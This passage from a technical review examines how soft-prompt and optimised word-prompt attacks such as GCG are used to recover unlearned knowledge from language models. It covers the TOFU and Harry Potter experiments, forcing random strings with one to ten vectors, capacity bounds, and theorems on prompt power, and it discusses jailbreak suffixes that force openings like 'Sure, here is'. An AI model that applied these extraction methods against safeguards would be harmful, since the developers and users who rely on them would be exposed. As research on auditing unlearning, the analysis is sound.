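The unlearned model often begins its replies with two line breaks, which leads Chen and colleagues to suspect that the training overfitted to prompts laid out in that way. The 3.6% under plain questions may therefore depend partly on the layout, and a soft prompt may have succeeded partly by moving the model away from it. Schwinn and colleagues didn't try an optimised word prompt on these questions, so their experiment doesn't show how GCG would have done. *SoK* (2025), an overview of unlearning research, mentions another study in which GCG suffixes recovered 54% of the forgotten knowledge.

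### Scoring by word overlap

TOFU's answers are whole sentences, so Schwinn and colleagues scored replies with ROUGE-1 instead of a keyword search. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words a reply shares with a reference answer, ignoring word order. A score of 0 means no shared words, and 1 means all the words match.

On plain questions, the model unlearned by gradient ascent scored 0.28 and the one unlearned by gradient difference scored 0.26. The attack raised the scores to between 0.49 and 0.54 in all twelve configurations, and the number of vectors made little difference. A universal soft prompt optimised on a quarter of the questions reached 0.52 on the others.

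These results look stronger than the Harry Potter ones, but they are harder to interpret because ROUGE counts matches on words that carry no information. Suppose the reference is "Her father was a baker and her mother was a nurse" and the reply is "Her father was a teacher and her mother was a lawyer". Both facts in the reply are wrong, but nine of its eleven words match the reference, so it scores 0.82.

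A damaged model can also score low for reasons unrelated to forgetting. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) compared several unlearning methods with a model retrained without the forgotten authors. With 5% or 10% of the authors removed, the standard methods scored significantly below the retrained model on ROUGE because most of their output was nonsense. If the same is true of the 1% set, part of the rise from 0.28 to about 0.5 could come from the soft prompt helping the model write normal sentences again. A fluent sentence about an author's parents will share many words with the reference answer whether or not the model remembers the parents.

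Repeated tries add to the problem because the reported score is cumulative, taken over all replies to a question, and the best of many replies will usually overlap with the reference more than a typical one does. (Schwinn and colleagues write that they took the minimum, presumably meaning the maximum.) They also call the plain-question scores cumulative, but under greedy decoding the model gives the same reply each time the question is repeated. They report no sampling baseline for TOFU, though one would have been at least as useful there as on the Harry Potter questions.

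A preliminary experiment on Llama 3 used the same measure to test whether a soft prompt can extract text from a model's original training data. The experiment involved no unlearning. It used pairs of consecutive sentences from the first Harry Potter book, 527 for optimisation and 100 for testing. One universal soft prompt, placed after the first sentence of each pair, was optimised to make the second sentence likely. The input also included a written instruction to continue a paragraph from the book, since most of the sentences don't reveal their source. On the unseen test pairs, the ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.11 to 0.22.

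The experiment optimised the soft prompt on real sentences from the book. The 100 test sentences were held out, but the prompt could still encode the characters' names, the usual sentence length and the style, all of which raise the overlap with any other page of the book. A score of 0.22 is also far from a verbatim copy. Running the same attack on a novel published after the model's training would show how much of the gain comes from these features alone. Without that comparison, the doubling is weak evidence that the soft prompt extracted memorised text.

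### What a model that never saw the facts would score

TOFU already has this control, since researchers routinely use the model fine-tuned without the forgotten authors as a reference. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), for instance, compares how strongly the unlearned model and the reference model prefer correct answers to altered ones, and counts the unlearning as good if a statistical test finds no significant difference. The same comparison could be made under attack. The TOFU result would be strong evidence of retained memory if an answer-free soft prompt left the reference model near 0.3, but no evidence of it if the prompt raised that model to about 0.5 as well.

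Schwinn and colleagues didn't report this test. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether an affirmative target makes a model invent more, which is nearly the same omission. The unusual names in the Harry Potter questions partly make up for it, but TOFU's invented biographies do so less.

The control's score wouldn't be zero. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on questions it hadn't seen rose significantly, although TOFU's fictional authors are supposed to be unrelated. GPT-4 evidently followed patterns when it invented them, so a model that has read about some can guess better about the rest. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) also warns that leakage from the GPT-4-written data may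 keep an unlearned model from matching the reference exactly.

*Nullify* (2026), a paper on a method that suppresses facts by steering the model's internal states, gives an idea of the size of the effect for word prompts. It measures how often replies contain the exact answer, using about 11,200 prompts from six families of attack, and includes a retrained control. The table shows these rates as percentages.

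| Prompt | Original model | Retrained control | Nullify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97.5 | 8.5 | 25.3 |
| Paraphrased question | 47.8 | 12.8 | 21.8 |
| Prefix injection | 63.3 | 8.7 | 22.2 |
| Few-shot elicitation | 38.8 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Cloze or multiple choice | 28.5 | 21.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean of the six attack families | 39.1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The control gave the right answer to 8.5% of plain questions and to 21.0% of the cloze and multiple-choice prompts, where the format narrows the options. An evaluation that treated every correct answer as a leftover memory would wrongly find such memories in the control, which had none.

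The control also helps reveal remaining knowledge that the average over the attacks misses. On the plain question, the Nullify model leaks three times as often as the control, even though both average 9.5% over the attacks. The attacks hide the difference because most of them are poor ways of asking. Even the original model, which has all of the facts, gave far fewer correct answers under attack than to a plain question, so a low score under attack can result from a bad attack rather than forgetting.

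An optimised prompt may also supply the knowledge itself. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier attack that used a 100-token word prefix, optimised on fewer than ten examples, to bring an unlearned model to nearly 55% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. By their estimate, specifying that many answers takes about 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500, so the prefix could in principle contain the answers.

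To test this, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, optimised a prefix on it with seven of the questions, and gave that prefix to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, though its weights hadn't changed. They conclude that the prefix injected knowledge. But it seems unlikely that a prefix optimised on seven questions could supply the answers to over a thousand others. A better explanation may be that it made the model better at picking letters. This would fit their own results, in which the attack scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when the model had to write out the answer. Under either explanation, a rise in accuracy after optimising a prompt doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

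By the same arithmetic, soft prompts can hold far more information. One vector of 4,096 numbers at 16-bit precision holds about 65,000 bits, although a model can surely use only a fraction of them, so counting bits can't rule out that even a single vector contains the answers. The Schwinn experiments avoid this problem because the optimiser never saw an answer, and later evaluators have had to enforce the same rule for word prompts. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) dropped PAIR because its rewritten prefixes often contained clues or parts of the answers. It kept an improved version of GCG and the conversational attack Crescendo.

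No published test seems to have tried soft prompts trained without the answer on both an unlearned model and a control, with the same number of tries for each. The difference between the two scores would estimate how much the unlearned model remembers. Later studies have each done part of this experiment. Nullify tests a control, but with word prompts. Chen and colleagues attacked a model never trained on TOFU with soft prompts, but they used the answer itself as the target text.

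## Forcing random strings with one to ten vectors

To test whether a successful soft prompt is any evidence that a model remembers a fact, Chen and colleagues deliberately gave the optimiser the complete answer as its target text. The attack worked about equally well on models that had learned the answers, models that had unlearned them and models that had never seen them. It also worked on strings of random characters, which no model could have memorised. For those strings, a counting argument shows that vectors can do more than a word prompt of the same length, which none of the experiments on refusals or unlearning could establish.

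### The full answer as the target text

The attack appends soft tokens to a question x and adjusts them to maximise the probability of the whole answer c, P(c | x, soft tokens). Chen and colleagues started from the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens and ran up to 3,000 steps. If the model still didn't produce c, they doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16. Their proposed audit compares how many soft tokens are needed before and after unlearning. If unlearning worked, the unlearned model should need more.

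They tested this on TOFU with two models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, with 10% of the invented authors to be forgotten. The table gives the average number of soft tokens needed across all questions, with five runs per question. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), one of the seven unlearning methods, treats the answers to be forgotten as replies that people disliked.

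| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned by training to refuse | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent | 3.34 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned by gradient difference | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| Unlearned by knowledge distillation | 3.08 | 3.12 |
| Unlearned by NPO | 3.11 | 3.12 |
| Unlearned by NPO with gradient difference | 3.15 | 3.16 |
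| Unlearned by NPO with distillation | 3.23 | 3.24 |

The models in the top row had no TOFU answers to recover, yet about three soft tokens were enough to make them produce the answers. On Llama 3, the untrained model needed slightly fewer than the fine-tuned one. With 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer.

Chen and colleagues compared every pair of models with a t-test and found no significant difference. The lowest p-value was 0.509, for the fine-tuned Llama 2 against the version trained to refuse. Given the averages and standard deviations they report, that p-value corresponds to about 47 observations per model, although the forgotten tenth of TOFU has 400 questions. With 400 observations, the same averages would have given a p-value of about 0.05, so unlearning may have made the attack slightly harder without the test detecting it. But their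 main point doesn't depend on the test, because an attack that works on a model without the facts can't prove that another model has them.

The number of soft tokens also seems to be a poor measure of memory because the fine-tuned model still needed about three vectors, even though it should already give most of these answers without help. Much of the optimisation probably went into undoing the disturbance from the random tokens it started with.

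The Harry Potter results look similar. The unlearned Llama 2 needed 4.63 soft tokens on average with plain prompts, 4.12 in the chat format and 6.50 when two line breaks followed the prompt. Llama 3, which had not been trained to forget the books, needed 5.61, more than the unlearned model needed in the first two formats, so a higher number does not necessarily mean less knowledge. Three difficult prompts that took 16 soft tokens also had a large effect on the averages, and without them the chat figure fell to 1.61. Chen and colleagues left out the original Llama 2, the natural comparison, because it had written some of the test questions.

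They also looked for traces of memory in the optimised vectors themselves, by training a classifier to tell soft tokens made for the untrained model from those made for the fine-tuned one. The classifier fit its training examples but didn't give usable results on soft tokens from the unlearned models.

### Strings that no model has seen

Forcing random strings avoids an objection to the TOFU result, which is that the untrained model could produce much of each answer by itself. A fluent sentence about an author's parents is partly predictable from the question, so the soft tokens might have had little to add.

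Chen and colleagues drew each character uniformly from 94 printable ones: letters, digits and punctuation marks. This time the input was only the soft prompt, with no question, and they allowed 3,000 steps per soft token. One soft token was enough to make the model print 150 random characters, and ten were enough for over 400. At each length they tried five strings and found a working soft prompt for all five. (Their list of contributions says 150 random *tokens*, but the experiment used characters. The difference is large, since 150 random tokens from a 32,000-word vocabulary would hold more than twice as much information.)

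The researchers restarted stalled runs with a different random seed, up to ten times for a single string. A single success proves that a working vector exists, so the restarts don't weaken that claim, though they would matter for measuring how hard each string is to force. Computing power limited the experiment to ten vectors and 400 characters, so it doesn't show where the attack stops working.

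The strings were drawn at random after the model was trained, so the weights held no information about them. Only the soft prompt was chosen to produce a particular string, so the information about the string must have come from there, with the model's weights acting as a decoder. In this sense, the attack writes information into the model instead of reading it out. Chen and colleagues describe it as an extreme case of prompt tuning, in which each soft prompt is fitted to a single example.

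The result also creates a problem for *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025), which proposes measuring how far a behaviour is from a model's normal range by counting the soft tokens needed to produce it. If one soft token is enough, the behaviour counts as "trivially accessible". By that standard, 150 characters of random punctuation and letters would be trivially accessible too. The proposal is more reasonable in the setting it describes, where one soft prompt has to produce a behaviour across many different inputs, because a single stored string wouldn't be enough.

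### Counting the word prompts

There are 94¹⁵⁰ strings of 150 such characters. Picking out one of them takes 150 × log₂ 94, or about 983 bits. Under greedy decoding, with the rest of the input fixed, prompts of n tokens can produce at most |V|ⁿ different strings. To be able to produce any of the 94¹⁵⁰ strings, n must satisfy

n ≥ 983 / log₂ |V|

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token holds about 15 bits and n must be at least 66. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so each holds about 17 bits and the minimum is 58. Chen and colleagues used both models but don't say which one produced the random strings. For 400 characters, or about 2,622 bits, the minimum is 176 word tokens on Llama 2 and 155 on Llama 3, compared with ten soft tokens.

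These minimums are for producing *every* string. A particular string could have a much shorter prompt, but there are so few short prompts that the chance is negligible. The probability that some one-token word prompt produces a random 150-character string is below 1 in 10²⁹⁰ on either model. On Llama 2, all the 65-token prompts together can produce fewer than one in a thousand of these strings.

Claim (a), that no word prompt of the same length produces the output, is therefore true of nearly all these strings, and almost certainly of the ones in the experiment. The argument covers every one-token prompt, whereas a failed search rules out only the prompts tried.

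Claim (b), that no word prompt of practical length works, is probably false for the same strings, since a prompt can quote the string. Quoting it takes at most roughly one token per character, plus a few for the instruction. If Llama 2 copies accurately, the shortest working word prompt for a typical string has between 66 and about 160 tokens, a small part of the 4,096 the model can read.

The counting argument also doesn't apply to the earlier attacks. It works only because the set of possible targets is astronomically large. It doesn't rule out a short word prompt that produces one particular string, such as "Sure, here is a guide" or "Her father was a baker".

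### How much one vector can hold

The same kind of count gives an upper limit on the number of tokens a vector can encode. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as L ≤ d × b / log₂ |V|, where L is the number of output tokens, d the width of the vector, b the number of bits per entry and |V| the vocabulary size. A vector of 4,096 16-bit entries holds roughly 65,000 bits, enough in principle for about 10,000 of the random characters in Chen's test. Experiments have measured how much of this capacity a model can use.

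The earliest measurement of this kind is by Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. He changed the vectors at the first *a* positions of the input, directly after the embedding layer and with no limit on the size of the change, so in effect he was optimising soft tokens. The targets were random tokens. He found that the longest target he could force half of the time, t_max, grew in proportion to *a*:

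t_max = κ × a

The number of output tokens that one vector controls, κ, was about 24 for the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, and 128 for the one with 1.4 billion. It didn't always increase with model size. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia reached only 105, and Microsoft's Phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached 43.

Fort suspected that control depends on how many bits the attacker can set. Fixing one bit of output took 15 to 25 bits of vector across the Pythia models and 27 to 49 across the other models he tested.

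Fort also tried word prompts on the smallest Pythia, testing every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn. He needed about eight word tokens to force one output token, whereas a single vector forced 24. Words were more efficient per bit, however, taking about 8 bits of prompt per bit of output compared with 22 for vectors, so the advantage of vectors in this experiment came from the number of bits each one contains. Fort attributes the efficiency of words to the model having been trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors.

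The figure of eight tokens depends on the search. The counting bound requires only that forcing t arbitrary tokens take at least t word tokens, while Fort's search used about 33 to force four. A single greedy pass may miss shorter prompts, so the range between four and 33 again falls under claim (c).

Kuratov and colleagues later found much higher capacities in newer models. They placed one trained vector in front of a text and measured how long the text could be before accuracy fell below 99%. Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose and 792 tokens of random dictionary words. Pythia-1.4B reached 139 tokens of random words, close to Fort's 128, though the two experiments used different random text and standards of success.

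The harder a text was for the model to predict, the less of it one vector could reproduce. Kuratov and colleagues measured this difficulty as the text's cross-entropy, the number of bits the model would need to encode it without the vector. One vector could remove a roughly fixed number of bits, about 4,500 to 4,900 for Llama-3.1-8B, whether the text was a novel, recent fan fiction or random words. The model reproduced texts below that number without errors. If the same capacity applied to Chen's random characters, one vector could hold nearly 700 of them, so 150 is unlikely to be the limit for Llama 3.

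This plausibly explains the flat TOFU table. If a model has memorized an answer, it already assigns that answer high probability, so the soft prompt has to supply very few bits. The prompt has to supply more for a model that was never trained on the answer, but an answer of a sentence or two surely needs far fewer than 4,500 bits. A single vector can encode the whole answer in either case, so the difference that an auditor wants to detect disappears.

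Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy while giving the model the correct preceding text at each position, so an early mistake couldn't affect later predictions. A 792-token text could still contain several wrong tokens, and the model wouldn't generate all of these texts on its own. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed the preceding text. They fed in one trained vector followed by many copies of another and read the whole output from a single pass. Llama-3.1-8B still produced up to 512 tokens of random words at 99% accuracy. The model had no earlier words to continue from, so the content must have come from the vectors.

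In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) lengthened the target one token at a time and required perfect reconstruction. They found that a vector made this way can damage the model's other abilities. Placing it before the input moderately lowered scores on multiple-choice tests, even when the original text was also present, and performance collapsed almost entirely on tasks where the model had to write its answers. Evidently, a vector can make a model print a sentence without giving it usable knowledge of what the sentence means. An auditor could therefore ask a different question that depends on the same fact. If the model prints "Her father was a baker" but can't say which parent worked with bread, the sentence may have come from the vector. The test would be only suggestive, since a damaged model might also fail to use a fact it does remember.

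### Leaving the answer out

Everything above assumes that the optimiser's target text contains the answer. Schwinn and colleagues left the answer out of theirs, so their optimiser couldn't write it into the vectors. Chen and colleagues present their result as a problem for soft-prompt audits in general and cite Schwinn's attack as an example, but they didn't test attacks that leave the answer out of the target text.

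The original abstract of their paper called soft-token attacks "an inadequate tool for auditing unlearning". The evidence supports only the narrower claim in the November 2025 conference proceedings, where the abstract limits the criticism to "a strong auditor setting" and says that the attacks "must be used carefully".

Leaving the answer out addresses only part of the objection. The model may still guess it, and an experimenter who keeps the best of many replies is using the answer to choose them.

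Both kinds of target are still in use. The test suite in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) optimises word suffixes and soft suffixes towards "Sure, the answer is...". *BLADE* (2026) tests its new unlearning method with 20-token word suffixes that GCG optimises towards the correct answer. On the small Llama 3.2 model it uses, 20 tokens can hold up to about 340 bits. At Fort's rate of 8 bits of prompt per bit of output, that would fix around 40 bits of the answer, easily enough for a name or a profession. This figure is rough because the rate comes from a different model and a cruder search. A success in such a test would be ambiguous, since the suffix itself may have supplied the answer. A failure is more informative than it would be with an answer-free target, because the search had the answer available. However, it is still the result of only one search, with 200 steps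 and 25 questions.

### Designing a sound audit

Chen's result makes it even more important to run the same attack on a control model that was never trained on the facts. Random secrets can serve much of the same purpose, because the chance of guessing one is known in advance.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people with random birth years, blood types, social insurance numbers and Canadian postcodes, trained a model on them, and then applied unlearning to some of the records. Their auditor gets the model, the unlearning algorithm, the retained data and the questions, but no answers, and it needs no optimised prompt. At each step it picks the *least* likely letter or digit, on the theory that gradient ascent has pushed the right characters to the bottom of the ranking.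 After one version of gradient ascent, this recovered up to 97% of the postcodes.

A postcode in that format has about 17.6 million possible values, or 24 bits, so guessing can't explain the result. Blood types are much weaker evidence because there are only eight of them. The test reverses Chen's random-string test, in which the optimiser had a random string that the weights had never contained. The auditor didn't have the random strings that the weights had been trained on, so recovering them shows that they were still in the weights. Whether choosing the least likely character works depends on how the facts were suppressed, so a failure with another unlearning method would be little evidence of what the model retains.

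An auditor who trains a soft prompt on real answers needs to test it on held-out questions, as in the tests of universal attacks. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies this rule to models that also take images. It optimises one change to an image on a training set of forgotten items, tests that change on a separate set, and also reports performance on matched control examples.

Testing on held-out questions still requires a control model, because a soft prompt can carry general rules as well as particular answers. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026), a single optimised vector inserted into Llama-3.1-8B's internal states made the model perform up to nine different tasks with no written prompt and no measurable loss of accuracy. A vector with that much capacity could also encode the patterns in TOFU's invented biographies and improve the model's guesses about authors outside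 the training set.

The remaining safeguard is a limit on how much information the soft prompt can hold. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose an "injection budget", a fixed limit on the information an attack may add. The nominal size of a soft-prompt vector, 65,000 bits, is too large to be a useful budget because it would allow almost anything. Running Chen's random-string test on the model under audit, with the same optimiser and number of steps, would give a better figure. The longest string the attack can force gives a lower bound on the soft prompt's capacity. If an answer takes fewer bits than that, forcing the model to print it does not show that the answer came from the model rather than the soft prompt.

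Fort's experiments suggest how to bring the capacity down. He let the optimiser change only a random fraction f of the entries in each vector, or made one set of vectors force n different targets after n different contexts. The length he could control followed

t_max = κ × f × a / n

so halving the number of free entries, or doubling the number of targets, halved it. With a small enough capacity, the comparison that Chen and colleagues attempted might start to work, because a remembered answer would still fit and an unknown one would not. On Llama-3.1-8B, going by the capacity that Kuratov and colleagues measured, holding less than the 24 bits of a postcode would mean leaving only about 20 of a vector's 4,096 entries free. That is an extrapolation from a different model family and far below the smallest fraction Fort tried, which was an eighth. It's also unclear whether so restricted a vector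 could bring out a fact that the model does remember, so an auditor would have to try it first on facts that nobody had asked the model to forget.

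## What has been proved about word prompts and vector prompts

The counting argument for random strings uses only one fact about a model, the size of its vocabulary. Other theorems depend on how transformers work. One shows that for any output vectors, some sequence of input vectors produces them. Another shows that no word prompt can make a model give certain sets of answers. A third shows that word prompts can make a single model compute anything a computer can. These results are compatible, despite appearing to contradict one another, because each fixes different things in advance (the weights, the question, the length of the answer) and lets different things vary.

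### An input for every output vector

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that the blocks of a modern transformer are surjective as functions from vectors to vectors. The result holds for any fixed weights, provided the attacker can choose any input vectors.

The proof depends on two features of these blocks. A block has residual connections, which means that it adds the result of each computation to its input instead of replacing the input. It also normalises the input to a standard length before each computation. Each step therefore has the form

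g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

where LN is the normalisation and f is either attention, which mixes information between positions, or a small network that works on each position separately. Because LN(x) has a limited length, f(LN(x)) does too. Call the limit M. However large x is, the step moves it by at most M.

In one dimension, it is easy to see what follows. If x is very negative, so is g(x), and if x is very large, so is g(x). A continuous function like this passes through every value in between. For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. To reach a target y, the attacker needs an x for which

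x = y − f(LN(x))

The right-hand side sends every point in a ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 to a point in the same ball. Some x must therefore equal its own image, and for that x, g(x) = y. Jiang and Haghtalab give a second proof, which gradually shrinks the added term to zero, turning g into the identity function. The Brouwer degree, a topological quantity, stays at 1 throughout, and a solution exists whenever this degree is nonzero.

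The same argument works for a whole sequence of vectors, and a stack of surjective blocks is surjective too. Attention without the residual connection doesn't have this property. Its output at the second position is a weighted average of terms from the first and second inputs. For many choices of model weights, the second input's share falls so fast as that input grows that its contribution stays bounded, so a small first output can't occur together with a very large second one. The small networks in each block aren't surjective on their own either, so the result comes from the residual connection.

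The equation for x also shows that the input lies within a distance M of the target. For a large target, the attacker is more or less writing the desired output into the input, and the residual connection carries it through. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that even the identity function, which computes nothing, is surjective. Surjectivity is therefore not evidence of what a model knows, since a transformer has it even if its weights are random or it never saw the facts an auditor is looking for. This agrees with experiments in which Chen and colleagues forced answers out of models that had never learned them.

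### From output vectors to text

Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems assume direct control of the input embeddings and don't directly apply to attacks with words. Even without a length limit, there are only countably many word prompts, so they miss almost all of the continuum of output vectors. As with the steered states that Mishra and colleagues studied, we can infer little from this about which text word prompts can produce, because text depends only on which token scores highest. If a token's embedding gives that token a higher score than any other, a final vector far enough in the embedding's direction makes the token almost certain.

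A model can't produce every probability distribution over tokens, though. In Llama 2, a final vector of 4,096 numbers determines the scores of 32,000 tokens, so most combinations of scores can't occur. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, tested how much this matters by optimising five-token prefixes to bring a model's next-token distribution close to a target. Soft prefixes generally came closer than word prefixes on a small Llama 3.2 model, and mixed prefixes improved as the share of soft tokens increased. Some of the gap may be due to the word search, which updated one token at a time from left to right. Even soft prefixes struggled with targets of moderate entropy, which spread the probability over many tokens but not evenly. Models with random weights showed the same pattern, so pre-training isn't the cause. But soft prefixes had almost no trouble with low-entropy targets,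 where nearly all the probability is on a few tokens. An attacker needs distributions like these to force a particular text.

A bigger gap between the theorem and real attacks is that the theorem lets the attacker choose one input vector for each output vector, whereas in ordinary generation the attacker chooses only the prompt. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a simplified version of ordinary generation, in which the model's first output vector b₁ directly becomes the next input, is never surjective. All the blocks together can move a vector by at most some distance C, so the second output b₂ is always within C of b₁, and no prompt can produce two successive outputs further apart than that.

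Jiang and Haghtalab call this limitation "arguably reassuring", but it gives little protection because it concerns exact pairs of vectors, not text. Chen and colleagues found single vectors that forced models to output long random strings, despite the same limit on how far the blocks can move a vector. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that a model that isn't surjective may still be able to produce every harmful output and be unable to produce only some harmless ones.

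They also tested their theory on GPT-2. The targets were 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 can't have seen, and 25 sequences of up to 50 random words. Gradient descent found the input vectors one position at a time, taking about ten seconds per token, and succeeded on all 45 targets. This result confirms the theorem, but the test used one vector for every output token and read the outputs directly instead of letting the model generate. Other experiments, with random strings and compressed texts, got far more tokens out of each vector.

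An attacker who supplies new input at every step is in a stronger position. Jiang and Haghtalab consider a robot controller that chooses an action after each observation. They prove that for almost any sequence of actions, there is a sequence of observations that produces it. This theorem also allows any input vectors, and real cameras and sensors may be unable to produce the required ones.

For text, the attacker must already know the target. Jiang and Haghtalab compare this to asking a model to repeat something. They point out that many jailbreaks force only a known opening, such as "Sure, here is". Surjectivity is relevant to that opening but not to what the model writes after it.

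They take the theorem as further evidence that safety training isn't enough by itself, and contrast such training with output filtering. The conclusion about safety training is reasonable, but the theorem offers little support for filters against the same attacker, because someone who can set the embeddings usually runs the model on their own machine and can leave the filter out.

### What a prefix cannot change

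In most uses of a soft prompt, the question's tokens stay fixed and the optimiser changes only the vectors around them. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) examines what those vectors can and can't do.

A transformer can be constructed in which one soft token can produce any sequence of N tokens, because each entry of the vector stores one token of the sequence. A single word token could select at most |V| sequences, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The random-string experiments found something similar in ordinary trained models.

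The limitation comes from the way attention works. At each position, attention takes a weighted average of value vectors from the positions it can see, with weights that add up to one. Let o be the average over the question's tokens. Adding a prefix vector with value v and weight a changes the output to

(1 − a) × o + a × v

A prefix reduces the attention on every token in the question by the same factor, so a three-to-one split between two tokens stays three to one. Within one attention layer, a prefix can therefore shrink the original output and add a vector to it, but it can't change how attention is divided among the question's tokens. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the model weights that determine the attention scores.

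In a deeper model, the prefix has already altered the question's vectors by the time they reach the second layer, so attention there can shift indirectly. Petrov and colleagues therefore conclude only that prefixes can bring out skills a model already has, but may not be able to teach it tasks that require new patterns of attention.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a similar limitation for single-layer transformers. Under some conditions on the transformer's weights, there are two training examples with a token in common that no soft prompt of any length can make it reproduce together. The formula above suggests why. Suppose both examples end in the same token. That token gives the same relative weights to the prompt's vectors in both cases, so the prompt contributes the same v and pulls each output along a line towards it. If the two outputs need to move in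 directions that never meet, no v works for both, and a longer prompt doesn't help because adding vectors only changes v.

This doesn't contradict surjectivity, because Jiang and Haghtalab let the attacker choose every input vector and ask for only one output sequence at a time. Here, part of the input is fixed, and one prompt has to work for two examples.

### Transformers built to follow soft prompts

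Other theorems show that one soft prompt can make a suitable transformer memorise a finite dataset, so that it gives the right answer to every question on a list (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*; Wang and Lin, 2025, *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization*). Such results can't apply to every set of weights, because some single-layer transformers can't memorise even two examples this way.

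In a related group of theorems, researchers construct a transformer and then show that a long enough soft prompt can make it compute any function from some large class to within an error ε. Nakada, Ji and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier results of this kind in *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering*. Hu, Wang and colleagues needed only one attention layer and two feed-forward layers. In a second 2024 paper, Petrov and colleagues gave a prompt length that grows as a power of 1/ε, with an exponent of order p² for a function of p variables.

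Nakada and colleagues shorten the required prompt by using it to describe a small neural network, which the transformer then imitates. For functions of p variables that are β times differentiable, the length needed to reach an error of ε grows as ε^(−p/(2β)). With four variables, an error of 1% takes a number of vectors proportional to 100 if the function is twice differentiable, and to 10,000 if it is differentiable only once. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that the transformer outputs continuous vectors instead of choosing tokens.

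These results show that a soft prompt can in principle carry a whole dataset or program, but not that Llama or any other trained model can use one in this way.

### Deciding whether a word prompt exists

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that a version of the search for word prompts is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a transformer, a set of questions with desired answers, and a limit on the loss, whether the same word prompt, used with every question, can bring the loss below the limit. The prompt's length may be at most a constant times a fixed power of the answer length. Because the problem is NP-complete, a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for solving every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known ones. Most computer scientists believe that no such method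 exists.

Checking is easy, since it only takes running the model on the proposed prompt. To prove that finding a prompt is hard, Yu and colleagues start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions such as

(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)

and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Yu and colleagues build a transformer with one token for each variable. Including many copies of a variable's token in the prompt makes that variable true, and leaving the token out makes it false. The first layer measures how often each token appears, and the next tests the conditions. Each step of the desired answer corresponds to one condition, and the model gives the right token at that step only if the prompt satisfies the condition. In this small example, a prompt with many copies of A and D works. Finding a prompt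 for the transformer is therefore equivalent to solving the 3-SAT problem.

The result holds even for a single question and answer, and under greedy decoding. It gives a theoretical reason why finding a prompt is more conclusive than failing to find one. A working prompt is a short proof that such a prompt exists. Claims (a) and (b) assert that none exists, and there is probably no comparably short proof of that in general. An auditor therefore can't expect a fast, universal test that proves no prompt exists after a search has failed.

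The theorem, however, is about the worst case. The hard instances come from transformers that Yu and colleagues designed around logic puzzles, with vocabularies that grow with the puzzle. A trained model may be much easier to search. Jiang and Haghtalab likewise say of their own result that worst-case hardness doesn't make a model safe, because an attacker needs to succeed on only some harmful requests. The theorem also covers only word prompts. Experiments make it plausible that vectors are easier to search, but the theorem doesn't prove this without a matching result for soft prompts.

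### One word prompt for many questions

Yu and colleagues also ask what word prompts can achieve if finding them is no obstacle. They prove that, for a known list of questions and a limit on the length of the answers, someone can build a transformer that gives any chosen set of answers after a suitable word prompt. No question may be the beginning of another, which punctuation can ensure. The prompt essentially encodes the answers and the transformer decodes them, as with the "repeat this" prompt, except that one prompt has to hold the answers to every question.

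Yu and colleagues prove that if the length of the answers is not limited, then for some pairs of questions, no transformer of the kind they study can give every pair of answers using one word prompt for both. Their proof uses two questions of equal length, with answers that begin with the same long text y and differ only in the last token. Only finitely many pairs of answers can have a short working prompt, so for a suitable y, any working prompt would have to be long. The question would then be a tiny part of a very long input, and by the last token the model's outputs for the two questions would be almost identical, so it couldn't give a high probability to one token after the first question and to a different token after the second.

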